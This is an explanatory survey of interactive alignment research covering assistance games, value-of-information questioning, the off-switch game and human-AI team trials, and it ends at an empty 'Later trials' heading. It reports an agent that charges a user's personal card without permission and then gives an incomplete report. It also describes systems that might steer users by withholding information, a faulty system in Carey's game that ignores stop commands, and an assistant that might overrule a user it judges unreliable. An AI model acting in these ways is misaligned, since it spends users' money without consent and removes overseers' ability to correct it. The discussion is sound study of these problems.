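**Specification alignment** is agreement on what the system should produce. A coding assistant asked for a TODO app could first reply that it will write one in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items. The user can then object before the assistant writes any code. The assistant also has to tell the user when it cannot meet a request, for example when the user asks for a programming language it cannot write.

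**Process alignment** is agreement on how the system should produce a result, such as which software libraries it uses or whether it processes data on the user's own computer. The process can matter even when the result would be the same. For example, someone learning to program may want to write part of an app themselves.

**Evaluation alignment** means helping the user judge whether the result is right. The assistant could run the app in an isolated test environment or add comments to the code. Terry and colleagues distinguish verifying a result from the harder task of understanding it. A user can confirm that the app deletes items without understanding the code that deletes them.

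The user and the system do not need to agree completely before every action. If a draft is easy to produce and change, writing it first and correcting it afterwards is often quicker. Terry and colleagues describe a spreadsheet tool that generates code from a request and translates the code into plain-language steps. The user edits the steps, and the tool rewrites the code to match. Agreement needs to come first when an action is expensive, risky or impossible to undo.

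Benchmarks rarely measure two of these objectives. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* reports an audit of 16 benchmarks, in which two trained coders recorded what each measures. None measured whether a system helps the user check its output, and only one even partly measured the user's control over the process. The audit took these categories from Terry and colleagues, so a different framework would have revealed other gaps.

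*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) keeps the three objectives and adds two that concern repeated use. The title stands for specification, process, evaluation, adaptation and recalibration.

**Adaptation alignment** concerns what a system should carry forward from past interactions. For example, a traveller in New York says that JFK airport is fine if it saves at least $100. If the system saves this as a default, it could send the traveller to JFK on a later trip when a short journey to the airport matters more. Few systems are built to avoid this mistake. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive systems for writing, coding, design and similar work, and found that the systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment.

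**Recalibration alignment** concerns how people adjust their trust, expectations and habits as they learn what a system can do. After several good bookings, a traveller may read the agent's summary instead of the full itinerary, which is sensible only if the summaries mention everything important.

Long and Chilton also describe a case in which an agent completes its task but exceeds its authority. A user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent finds a suitable flight and tries to pay from the company's account, which has expired. It then finds the user's personal card saved on the booking page, pays with that, and reports only that the flight is booked and everything is set.

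The agent treated permission to book the flight as permission to decide who pays for it. This is a failure of process alignment, though a test that checked for a valid ticket on the right flight would count the booking as a success. A better understanding of which flight the user wanted would not have prevented it. The report is also a failure of evaluation alignment, because the user cannot object to a change of card they have not heard about. The agent could have avoided both failures by asking about the card before paying, whereas mentioning it afterwards would have fixed only the report.

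The consequences can last beyond the one booking. Suppose the user agreed to pay by personal card just once, and the agent then suggested the same card for every trip. Long and Chilton point out that a user who keeps accepting for convenience turns a workaround into a routine, paying in advance and claiming the money back each time. A user who has only ever seen reassuring summaries also has reason to check less. These are illustrations, and Long and Chilton do not measure how often agents behave this way.

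### Rewarding one reply or the whole exchange

Standard RLHF maximises the expected score $\hat r(x,y)$ of a single output $y$ given an input $x$. Chen and colleagues contrast this with an objective defined over a trajectory, the full sequence of contexts and actions in an interaction:

$$\tau=(x_1,a_1^{H},a_1^{AI},\;x_2,a_2^{H},a_2^{AI},\;\dots,\;x_T,a_T^{H},a_T^{AI}).$$

There are $T$ steps. At step $t$, $x_t$ is the context that both sides can observe, $a_t^{H}$ is what the human does and $a_t^{AI}$ is what the system does. The history $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. The value of the whole interaction is the sum of the rewards from its steps:

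$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^*\big(x_t,a_t^{H},a_t^{AI};\tau_{<t}\big).$$

The reward $r^*$ is the true value of a step, which nobody can observe directly. The goal of training is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G(\tau)]$. The expectation averages $G$ over the trajectories that could occur when the policy interacts with a person.

The trajectory objective covers a longer interaction, and it also differs from the other objective because the system's replies help determine the situations in which the policy later earns rewards. Its reward also depends on what the person does and on the history.

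Choosing the best reply at each step can make the whole interaction worse, as an invented example shows. Elena asks an assistant for a hotel. Each reply receives up to 10 points for how much it helps her at that step. After the first step, the assistant always gives the highest-scoring reply available.

| First reply | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List some hotels | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
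| Ask whether anyone has trouble with stairs | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |

If the assistant lists hotels, Elena picks a pretty third-floor room at step 2 and the assistant books it. At step 3, she realises that her father cannot get up there. The free cancellation period has ended, so the best the assistant can do is find her a more expensive replacement. If the assistant instead asks about stairs, she gets less help at step 1, but the assistant then offers only hotels with lifts and books one of them. Training on single replies favours the list because it scores 7 at the first step and the question scores 4.

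The trajectory objective does not always favour asking a question. If the whole family could manage stairs, the list would lead to scores of 7, 8 and 8, a total of 23, while asking would still lead to 20. Let $p$ be the probability that someone cannot manage stairs. The average total for the list is then $15p+23(1-p)=23-8p$, so asking is better only if $p$ is greater than 3/8.

The history of an interaction matters because the same action can be more useful at one time than another. Asking Elena to approve a hotel is a useful safeguard while she still opens the listings, but it protects her much less once she approves everything from her phone.

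The formula does not specify what $r^*$ should measure. If it measured the user's pleasure at each step and conversations could vary in length, a system could raise its total simply by keeping people talking. For coding, Chen and colleagues propose judging whether the developer and the assistant together produce correct, maintainable code with proper human oversight, rather than whether the developer accepts each suggestion.

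### Why fixed preferences may not be enough

The argument that static alignment is insufficient rests on three premises: people often begin without knowing exactly what they want, a system's replies change what happens later, and people adapt to the system.

**Incomplete intentions.** One objection is that a sufficiently capable model could infer whatever the user left out. This has a precedent, since early language models followed instructions poorly until developers trained them to do it. Whether inference is enough depends on why the information is missing, and Ram and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. The user may not mind, as with two equally good seats on a plane. The user may have a preference but not have stated it, as when Elena hates early departures but hasn't said so. Or the user may not have a preference yet, as when Elena can't know whether she prefers a fishing village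 or a lively town until she has looked at both.

A capable model can choose the seat and can often work out the departure time from past bookings, but it cannot recover a preference that Elena has not formed. It might predict that she will like the village, but it would still need to show her the options because she has not chosen yet. Her need for a lift is an intermediate case, because she knows that her father cannot manage stairs but has not yet concluded that the hotel must have a lift.

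Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, developed a training method for users who have not formed their preferences. They describe someone who asks for a personal essay, dislikes the draft without knowing why, and has no answer when the assistant asks what tone they want. After seeing one version that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realises that they want something personal but restrained. In a simplified form of the model,

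$$I_{t+1}=I_t\cup\{\,i\in R(I_t):\phi(y_t,i)=1\,\}.$$

Here $I_t$ is the set of requirements the user has formed by turn $t$, and $R(I_t)$ contains more specific ones that the user would recognise but has not yet thought of. The function $\phi(y_t,i)$ equals 1 if the assistant's reply $y_t$ asks directly about requirement $i$ or shows an example that meets it. The user can only ask for things already in $I_t$. Someone who wants a poem about an animal may realise only after reading a draft about a dog that the animal should be a pet, and only then ask for one.

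The experiments provide only modest support for the premise. When Kim and colleagues instructed a small Llama model to help simulated users discover what they wanted in a drawing, its discovery score fell from 45.6 to 40.0, because it mostly asked questions that the users were designed to be unable to answer. In a separate study, 75 people each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of another small model. The share who rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10 was 84% for the specially trained version and 80% for the original, a difference of one person among the about 25 who used each version.

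Earlier research on writing and design, which Kim and colleagues build on, provides better evidence. It found that people work out what they want partly by making drafts and judging them. The premise is therefore fairly well supported for open-ended work, but the objection mostly holds for well-defined tasks, such as finding the cheapest direct flight on a given date.

**Effects on later behaviour.** Li and colleagues' experiments with edited conversations showed directly that replies affect what comes next, which few people would dispute. The more serious objection is that developers cannot train on long-run rewards because they cannot measure them. Chen and colleagues held a workshop for 70 researchers in September 2025, where participants named the lack of standard metrics, limited access to interaction data and the scarcity of long-term studies as major obstacles. Chen and colleagues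 accept that static methods are still useful, and say that work on whole interactions should complement them.

Some long-run results are measurable, such as whether a customer cancels a booking or whether a program still passes its tests a month later, but optimising them carries its own risk. Chen and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for later outcomes might learn to steer users by withholding information or making them sceptical. Standard RLHF has the advantage of avoiding this, because the system gains nothing in training from influencing the user's next message. The measurement problem is a good reason to be careful about what developers optimise, but good single replies still need not add up to a good exchange, as the hotel example shows.

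A related objection is that much of this is product design rather than alignment. In the payment case, the booking software could require the user's confirmation before charging a new card. That rule would work with any model and would probably cost much less than retraining one. Chen and colleagues reply that design and alignment are hard to separate, because a model's behaviour changes what people check and what they delegate.

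*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* tested three models with four designs, ranging from a plain chatbot to one with explicit instructions to help the user check the answer. Coders scored 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 for how much the model helped the user do this. The instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four designs. With only about 15 transcripts for each combination of model and design, the experiment could have missed a small effect on GPT-4o. Still, a design that works very well with one model may do little for another, so designers cannot always solve the problem alone, though they should use a simple rule where one is enough.

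Drawing on a review of more than 400 papers, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that alignment has to work in both directions. Developers need to fit AI to human goals and values, and they also need to help people and societies adapt to AI as it changes. A reasonable reading of the second part is that people need to understand what a system does to direct or supervise it well, not that they should conform to machines. For example, someone who wrongly believes that an assistant remembers every preference will stop mentioning the important ones, and training the assistant on fixed preferences will not correct that belief.

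There is some evidence that results improve when the person and the AI adapt to each other. *Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) reports 85.5% success on a collaborative navigation task with mutual adaptation, compared with 70.3% for the baseline. Navigation success is easy to score, but a higher score does not show whether the person has adapted in a way that is good for them.

The main objection to two-way alignment is that people may adapt to a bad system and so help keep it in place. Suppose Elena notices that the fragile assistant forgets her budget, and starts typing "maximum €5,000" in every message. The errors stop and the partnership appears to improve, but only because she is doing the assistant's work. Long and Chilton respond that human adaptation counts as alignment only if people's expectations match the system's real abilities and remain open to revision.

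That condition is necessary but not sufficient. Elena's belief that the assistant forgets is accurate, and she could drop the habit whenever she liked. Her workaround still hides the fault from the developers, whose records now show fewer mistakes. Long and Chilton suggest that agents periodically revisit old arrangements, for example by mentioning that the company account works again and offering to switch back. This would help with a default the agent has saved, but Elena's habit is not in the agent's memory, so the developers would have to find it by studying how she uses the assistant.

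## Uncertainty about what the user wants

In the hotel example, asking Elena about stairs was worth it only if the chance of a problem was above 3/8. An assistant can make that comparison only if it keeps track of how unsure it is about what she wants. If it treats its first reading of her request as certain, it has no reason to ask. The assistance game is a formal model that includes this uncertainty. In it, a person and an assistant share one goal, but only the person knows the goal at the start.

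### A goal that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to fix two problems with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from their behaviour. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts the goal it infers will try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes people pursue their goals as efficiently as possible, but teaching a robot can require less efficient behaviour, such as pausing to show it where the spare coffee is.

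In an assistance game, the goal is a parameter $\theta$, which comes from a probability distribution $P_0$ that both sides know. The person sees $\theta$ and the assistant does not. At each step, both observe the state of the world $s_t$, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Together they try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P_0}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R\big(s_t,a_t^{H},a_t^{AI};\theta\big)\Big],$$

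where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. This resembles the trajectory objective of Chen and colleagues, except that the reward depends explicitly on something the assistant has to find out. The person therefore gains by teaching and the assistant by learning, although the reward mentions neither.

The assistant learns by updating its belief $b(\theta)$, the probability it gives to each possible goal, whenever the person does something:

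$$b_{t}(\theta)\;\propto\; b_{t-1}(\theta)\;\pi^{H}\big(a_t^{H}\mid s_t,\theta\big).$$

Here $\pi^{H}$ is the assistant's model of the person, which gives the probability of each action for someone with goal $\theta$. Suppose the assistant assigns a 70% probability to Elena wanting a hotel by the beach and 30% to her wanting one in the old town. She then asks how late the museums stay open. If 20% of people who want the beach and 60% of people who want the old town would ask that, multiplying each by its prior probability gives 0.14 and 0.18, and the probability that she wants the beach falls to 0.14/0.32, or about 44%.

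Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal assistant needs only the current state and its belief about what the person wants, not the rest of the history. They also showed that a person who knows the assistant is learning should sometimes act differently from someone working alone. In their example, a person makes two items of office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

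### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the assistant still gives the beach a probability of 0.7. Booking the right kind of hotel is worth 1, booking the wrong kind is worth −1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 for Elena's time and patience. Booking by the beach without asking is worth $0.7-0.3=0.4$ on average. Asking first is worth $1-0.1=0.9$ if she always answers accurately.

People also misread questions and answer carelessly. If Elena's answers are right 80% of the time, asking is worth $0.8-0.2-0.1=0.5$, still slightly better than booking without asking. If they are right 70% of the time, asking is worth only 0.3. An answer of "old town" then moves the assistant's belief to exactly 50-50, so neither answer gives it a reason to change its booking, and asking only loses 0.1. Asking and booking without asking are equally good when her answers are right 75% of the time.

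Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. Let $V(b)$ be the expected value of the best action under belief $b$, and let $b_y$ be the belief after answer $y$. The value of the information from question $q$ is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_{y}p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b),$$

and the assistant should ask when this exceeds the cost of the question. With accurate answers, Elena's question has a value of $1-0.4=0.6$ and a cost of 0.1.

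A simpler rule is to ask whenever confidence is below some fixed level, but the right level depends on the stakes and on the user's patience. With the values above and accurate answers, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. If a wrong booking is worth −10 instead of −1, the level rises to about 99%. If a wrong booking is again worth −1 but Elena is in a hurry and a question subtracts 0.4, the level falls to 80%. Dong and colleagues compared their rule with confidence levels and other methods tuned by hand for each task, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Without tuning, their rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

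Acting first is sometimes a better way to learn what the user wants than asking. Suppose the assistant only drafts a booking, and having to correct a wrong draft reduces its value to Elena by 0.1. The draft is right with probability 0.7, so drafting has an expected value of $1-0.3\times0.1=0.97$, compared with 0.9 for asking. This holds only if a wrong draft does no harm and Elena notices the error.

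In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes this comparison in ordinary language. A language model lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The system then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, revises the weights and estimates how good its next action would be. It also simulates acting immediately, including any correction the user might make, and chooses the option with the higher net value.

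On a benchmark of household tasks, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. It also beat an assistant that always asked by around six points. When users could easily correct an answer, the system often estimated no benefit from asking first. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt to how easily users could correct them. They also asked fewer questions the more reasoning effort they used, so more reasoning does not stop them from answering too early.

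The calculation covers only the next question, so it can miss a question that is useful only because of the one it leads to. It also does not determine when to ask during a long task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research on office work and computer use, which found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do the task.

### Why an assistant would accept correction

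A user who stops an assistant also gives it information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot with three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or block it. Let $U$ be the value of the action to the person, which the robot does not know, and let switching off be worth 0. If the person allows the action exactly when it is good for them, waiting is worth

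$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\geq\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the robot's other two options, so waiting is never worse than either. In Elena's case, booking at once is worth 0.4. Proposing the beach hotel and waiting is worth $0.7\times1+0.3\times0=0.7$, because she blocks the booking whenever the hotel is wrong.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain. If it is 99% confident that Elena wants the beach, booking is worth 0.98 and waiting 0.99, so even a small delay could outweigh the benefit of waiting. The advantage also shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If Elena makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $0.7-e$, so booking at once is better when $e$ is above 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not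 give the child an off switch.

The toddler example is sensible, but the same reasoning applies to any adult the assistant judges unreliable. Nothing in the game gives Elena the right to decide. The assistant defers to her because her choices are informative, and if it concludes that she is bad at judging flight connections, it has a reason to overrule her about Rome. The assistant therefore needs a separate rule to keep it within the authority a user has given it.

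### When the model of the person is wrong

All of this depends on the assistant's belief being roughly right. Bayesian updating cannot raise a goal's probability if it starts at zero. If the assistant's list of possible goals includes price, location and noise but not stairs, and Elena rejects a third-floor room to avoid the stairs, it will conclude that she wants something cheaper or quieter. Further objections could make it more confident of the wrong explanation.

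Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, uses a small game to show how such an error can remove a system's reason to accept correction. The person's goal $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if it is 1, while a safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system values the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, and even if told to stop, because it values that action above the safe one under either goal. The system is faulty and $\theta=1$ in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points that the best possible outcome could earn.

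A stop command that the system always obeys solves the problem in this game. The person orders the safe action, then stops the system if it starts the risky one, which gives an average value of 0.9. But a faulty system will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can. Carey concludes that developers should not rely on a learned model of human values for safe shutdown, and should look for a mechanism that works as long as one small, verified component is correct. This is a strong argument against treating uncertainty as a complete safety measure, but uncertainty is still as useful for tasks like choosing hotels.

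*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection. An assistance game can represent doubt about which goals a person has, but it assumes that a single scale of value exists. If some values cannot be traded off against each other, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, there is no such scale. The original model also treats $\theta$ as fixed and known to the person, so it does not describe Elena before she decides between a fishing village and a lively town. These objections matter less for tasks with a clear result, and most of the experiments use such tasks.

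Another difficulty is predicting what people will do. The original theory looks for the best pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), later researchers objected that real people will not reliably follow their policy. They proposed finding the assistant's best response to a realistic model of human behaviour, an approach that depends heavily on the quality of that model.

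### Building a house from a hidden plan

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a game with far more, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses in its grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the person sees the blueprint. Both gain a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point each time either does so incorrectly.

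PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, could build a house when it knew the plan but barely helped when it did not. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Laidlaw and colleagues thought that PPO was struggling to learn two things at once from a noisy score, namely what the person wanted and what to do about it. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates the two. It adapts AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves:

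1. A neural network reads the history of the game and makes four predictions: which assistant actions look promising, how much reward is still to come, which block belongs at each location, and what the person will do next.
2. A tree search simulates many possible futures. It tries an assistant action, samples a human response from the network's prediction, and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses the person might want.
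3. The assistant takes the actions that the search favours, playing alongside a simulated person.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the real blueprint and the simulated person's real actions. The process then repeats.

With a fixed simulated person, the best version of PPO built about 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27%. AssistanceZero also reduced the person's block actions from 200 to 158.

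The simulated person had to resemble real players, so the researchers compared eight models. Models trained only to score well built far too fast. After ten minutes, one had finished 99% of the house, compared with 80% for real people. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions well, but small errors accumulated, and the best had finished only about 41%. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which reached 75%. Assistants trained with this kind of model also worked best with the other simulated people.

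A comparison assistant was trained the way developers train language models before RLHF. It first learned to predict human building from 10,000 simulated games, then to imitate recordings of an expert human assistant. With the chosen simulated person, it built about 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. The simulated person needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitation-trained assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

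Sixteen people then built the same house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with each of the two assistants, and with a human expert. They rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the others.

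The study shows that an assistant can learn to act well under uncertainty about a very large number of goals, and that this also benefits real people. It does not show that assistance games beat current training for chatbots. It had no RLHF baseline, because it makes little sense to judge single actions such as a step to the left, and the imitation-trained assistant had few expert recordings to learn from. The study's blueprints also gave every block a correct answer, and Elena has nothing like that for a good holiday. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models by treating messages as actions. This would add to other attempts to train models to ask questions.

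### Games that one move can settle

Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation, even with AssistanceZero's shortcuts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of assistance games in which the person's first informative move reveals the goal, so the assistant doesn't need a long search.

In one example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. An ordinary goal-inferring robot assumes that the person is acting as if alone, so it treats a side block as the only sensible move for the first shape and one of two equally good moves for the second. If the robot's prior probability for the first shape is $b$, its new belief is at most $2b/(1+b)$.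 With $b=0.2$, this is only 1/3, so the robot still considers the second shape more likely and completes it by adding a block on top. The person has no way to get the first shape, because their only other move, putting a block on top, would also have ruined it.

The proposed robot assumes that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, since that move fits no other goal. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape, however unlikely it had thought that shape was. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning about each other gives the best possible result for the whole game if every goal has its own signalling moves and using them does not leave the person worse off. The proof also assumes that both sides know the prior probabilities, and it applies in the limit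 where both are perfectly rational.

These are demanding conditions. A move that suits several goals only narrows them down, and Lazarski and Fisac leave that case open. The only test is the block-building example, which had no human participants. A real person might put a block at the side without meaning to signal anything. Lazarski and Fisac reply that their robot is still more responsive to human actions than the ordinary one, which is true in this example, but a responsive robot can also react strongly to a careless move. In conversation, people can usually say which shape they want, so the result matters more for assistants that learn from actions, such as edits to a shared document.

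### Human input as a source of robustness

When two contractors disagree about a reply because the prompt has two reasonable readings, their judgements push the reward model's score in opposite directions, and the model does not record the ambiguity. In *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, Brown (2025) agrees that human data is noisy and ambiguous, but argues that a system can become more robust by instead representing the ambiguity and asking people for more information.

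In Brown's research programme, the system first keeps a range of reward functions that fit what people have shown or told it. It then looks for behaviour that does acceptably under all the plausible reward functions, instead of trying to identify the single correct one. If it is still too unsure to act, it asks for more input where it expects its errors to be largest.

The second part adds hedging as an alternative to acting on a guess or asking. Suppose a hotel between the beach and the old town is worth 0.6 to Elena whichever location she prefers. Booking it is better than guessing, which is worth 0.4, and takes none of her time. Asking is worth 0.9 if she answers accurately, but if her answers are right only 70% of the time, asking is worth less than the compromise. Hedging is most useful when the user is busy or does not yet know the answer.

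Whether human input makes a system more robust depends on how the system interprets it. In Carey's game, the person gives good instructions and the faulty system ignores them. Brown's approach reduces this risk by keeping several interpretations open, but it cannot help if none of them is right.

### How questions affect the checking of answers

The value-of-asking calculation assumes that asking a question gets an answer but doesn't otherwise change how the user behaves. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Is That Clear?*. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York, each with three firm requirements. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences, and the other half went straight to the assistant's recommendations. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements.

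In the smart-lock task, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. A flawed recommendation would match the answer but choose a lock that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the problem by comparing the recommendation with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

| Measure | Without questions | With questions |
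|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt understood (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Participants who answered the questions were more satisfied and asked for fewer changes to suit their preferences, but they also accepted more recommendations that broke their own requirements. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey about trust would not have detected this difference in what participants accepted.

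Acceptance rose by similar amounts for correct and flawed recommendations, so the questions seem to have made people more accepting without making them much worse at telling the two apart. Participants explicitly named the error in 30% of flawed recommendations with questions and 38% without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The effect was stronger when the error was in a part of the decision that participants had been asked about. Among those who answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation unchanged when it had such an error, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled, or that people may look less closely at text that reflects their own choice, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

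This harm is probably small for everyday decisions. Suppose one recommendation in five has an unrelated flaw, and the user loses 1 by accepting it. A 13-point rise in acceptance then causes an average loss of $0.2\times0.13\times1=0.026$, far less than the 0.5 that Elena gains from a question she answers accurately. The loss from each flaw would have to be about 20 times larger to cancel the benefit, which is possible in medicine or finance. The participants were not spending their own money or living with the result, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

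Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants show which requirements they have checked, and run extra checks on the parts of an answer they asked the user about. If Elena's assistant asks whether she prefers the beach or the old town, it should then check that the hotel it picks has a lift, because she is now less likely to check herself.

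## How well a person and an AI system do together

An assistant that asks good questions can give better recommendations and still leave its user less likely to notice flaws in them. Scoring the assistant's answers is therefore not enough to predict the quality of the user's final decisions. Researchers have to test the person and the system together and compare the joint result with a standard.

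### Two standards for a joint result

Chen and colleagues use a strict standard called complementarity, in which person and system together do better than either does alone. In the notation of their trajectory objective, it holds when

$$r^*\big(x_t,a_t^{H},a_t^{AI};\tau_{<t}\big)>\max\Big(r^*\big(x_t,a_t^{H},\varnothing;\tau_{<t}\big),\;r^*\big(x_t,\varnothing,a_t^{AI};\tau_{<t}\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that either the person or the AI system takes no action, so the right-hand side of the inequality is the better of the two solo results. The inequality describes a single step, but the experiments below compare final results.

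A weaker standard requires only that the person do better with the system than without it. Suppose a person alone solves 50 of 100 problems, an AI system alone solves 80, and the two together solve 70. This meets the weaker standard because the person solves 20 more problems with the system, but the pair still solves 10 fewer than the system alone. If the pair solved 85, it would meet both standards.

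A pair can do worse than its better member because someone has to choose between their answers when they disagree, and may choose wrongly. Suppose both are right on 40 problems, only the system is right on another 40, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on the rest. A person who could always tell which answer was right would get 90 right. Tossing a coin on the 50 problems that only one of them gets right would give an average score of 65. The person has to choose correctly on more than 20% of those 50 problems to beat their own score, and on more than 80% to achieve complementarity, which means beating the system's score as well.

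Another reason to involve a person, besides complementarity, is that some decisions are the user's to make, such as where Elena spends her holiday.

### Medical advice for the public

A patient and a model look well suited to assessing the patient's symptoms together, because the patient knows the symptoms and the model has the medical knowledge. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache during a night out. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

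Participants read one or two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose a response and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers.

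When the models received the full written scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, and chose the best response in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best response about as often as the assisted participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. If a third of the assisted participants named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

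The pairs therefore met neither standard when naming conditions. They did no better than the control group when choosing a response, and those using GPT-4o or Command R+ did worse than the model alone. Because the control group could search the web, the trial did not test whether a chatbot is better than no help at all.

The models' solo scores overstate how well they would do with patients, because the models worked from complete accounts written by doctors, which no patient starts with. The gap between these scores and the participants' scores measures how much was lost between the doctors' account and the participant's answer. It does not show that patients should leave the decision to the model, because the model would still depend on them to describe their symptoms.

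Bean and colleagues traced the loss by searching the conversations for relevant conditions:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the first drop came from users leaving out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations,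 the model was right at first and then added wrong suggestions when the user gave more detail.

The second drop was larger, at roughly 34 points compared with 26 for the first. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant ones. Two participants explained their choice partly by how humanlike the model seemed, and one of them said it had sounded confident. Better questions from the model could reduce the first drop, but users would still have to recognise the right answer.

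Two common ways of testing medical models did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 multiple-choice exam questions on the same conditions. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers then ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient in place of the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They also varied much less, choosing the best response either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario.

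The simulation did not show which scenarios people would find hard. If simulated scores had tracked human scores point for point, a regression line through them would have had a slope of 1, but the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a response and close to zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. This simulation would have given a developer false confidence.

### Later trials

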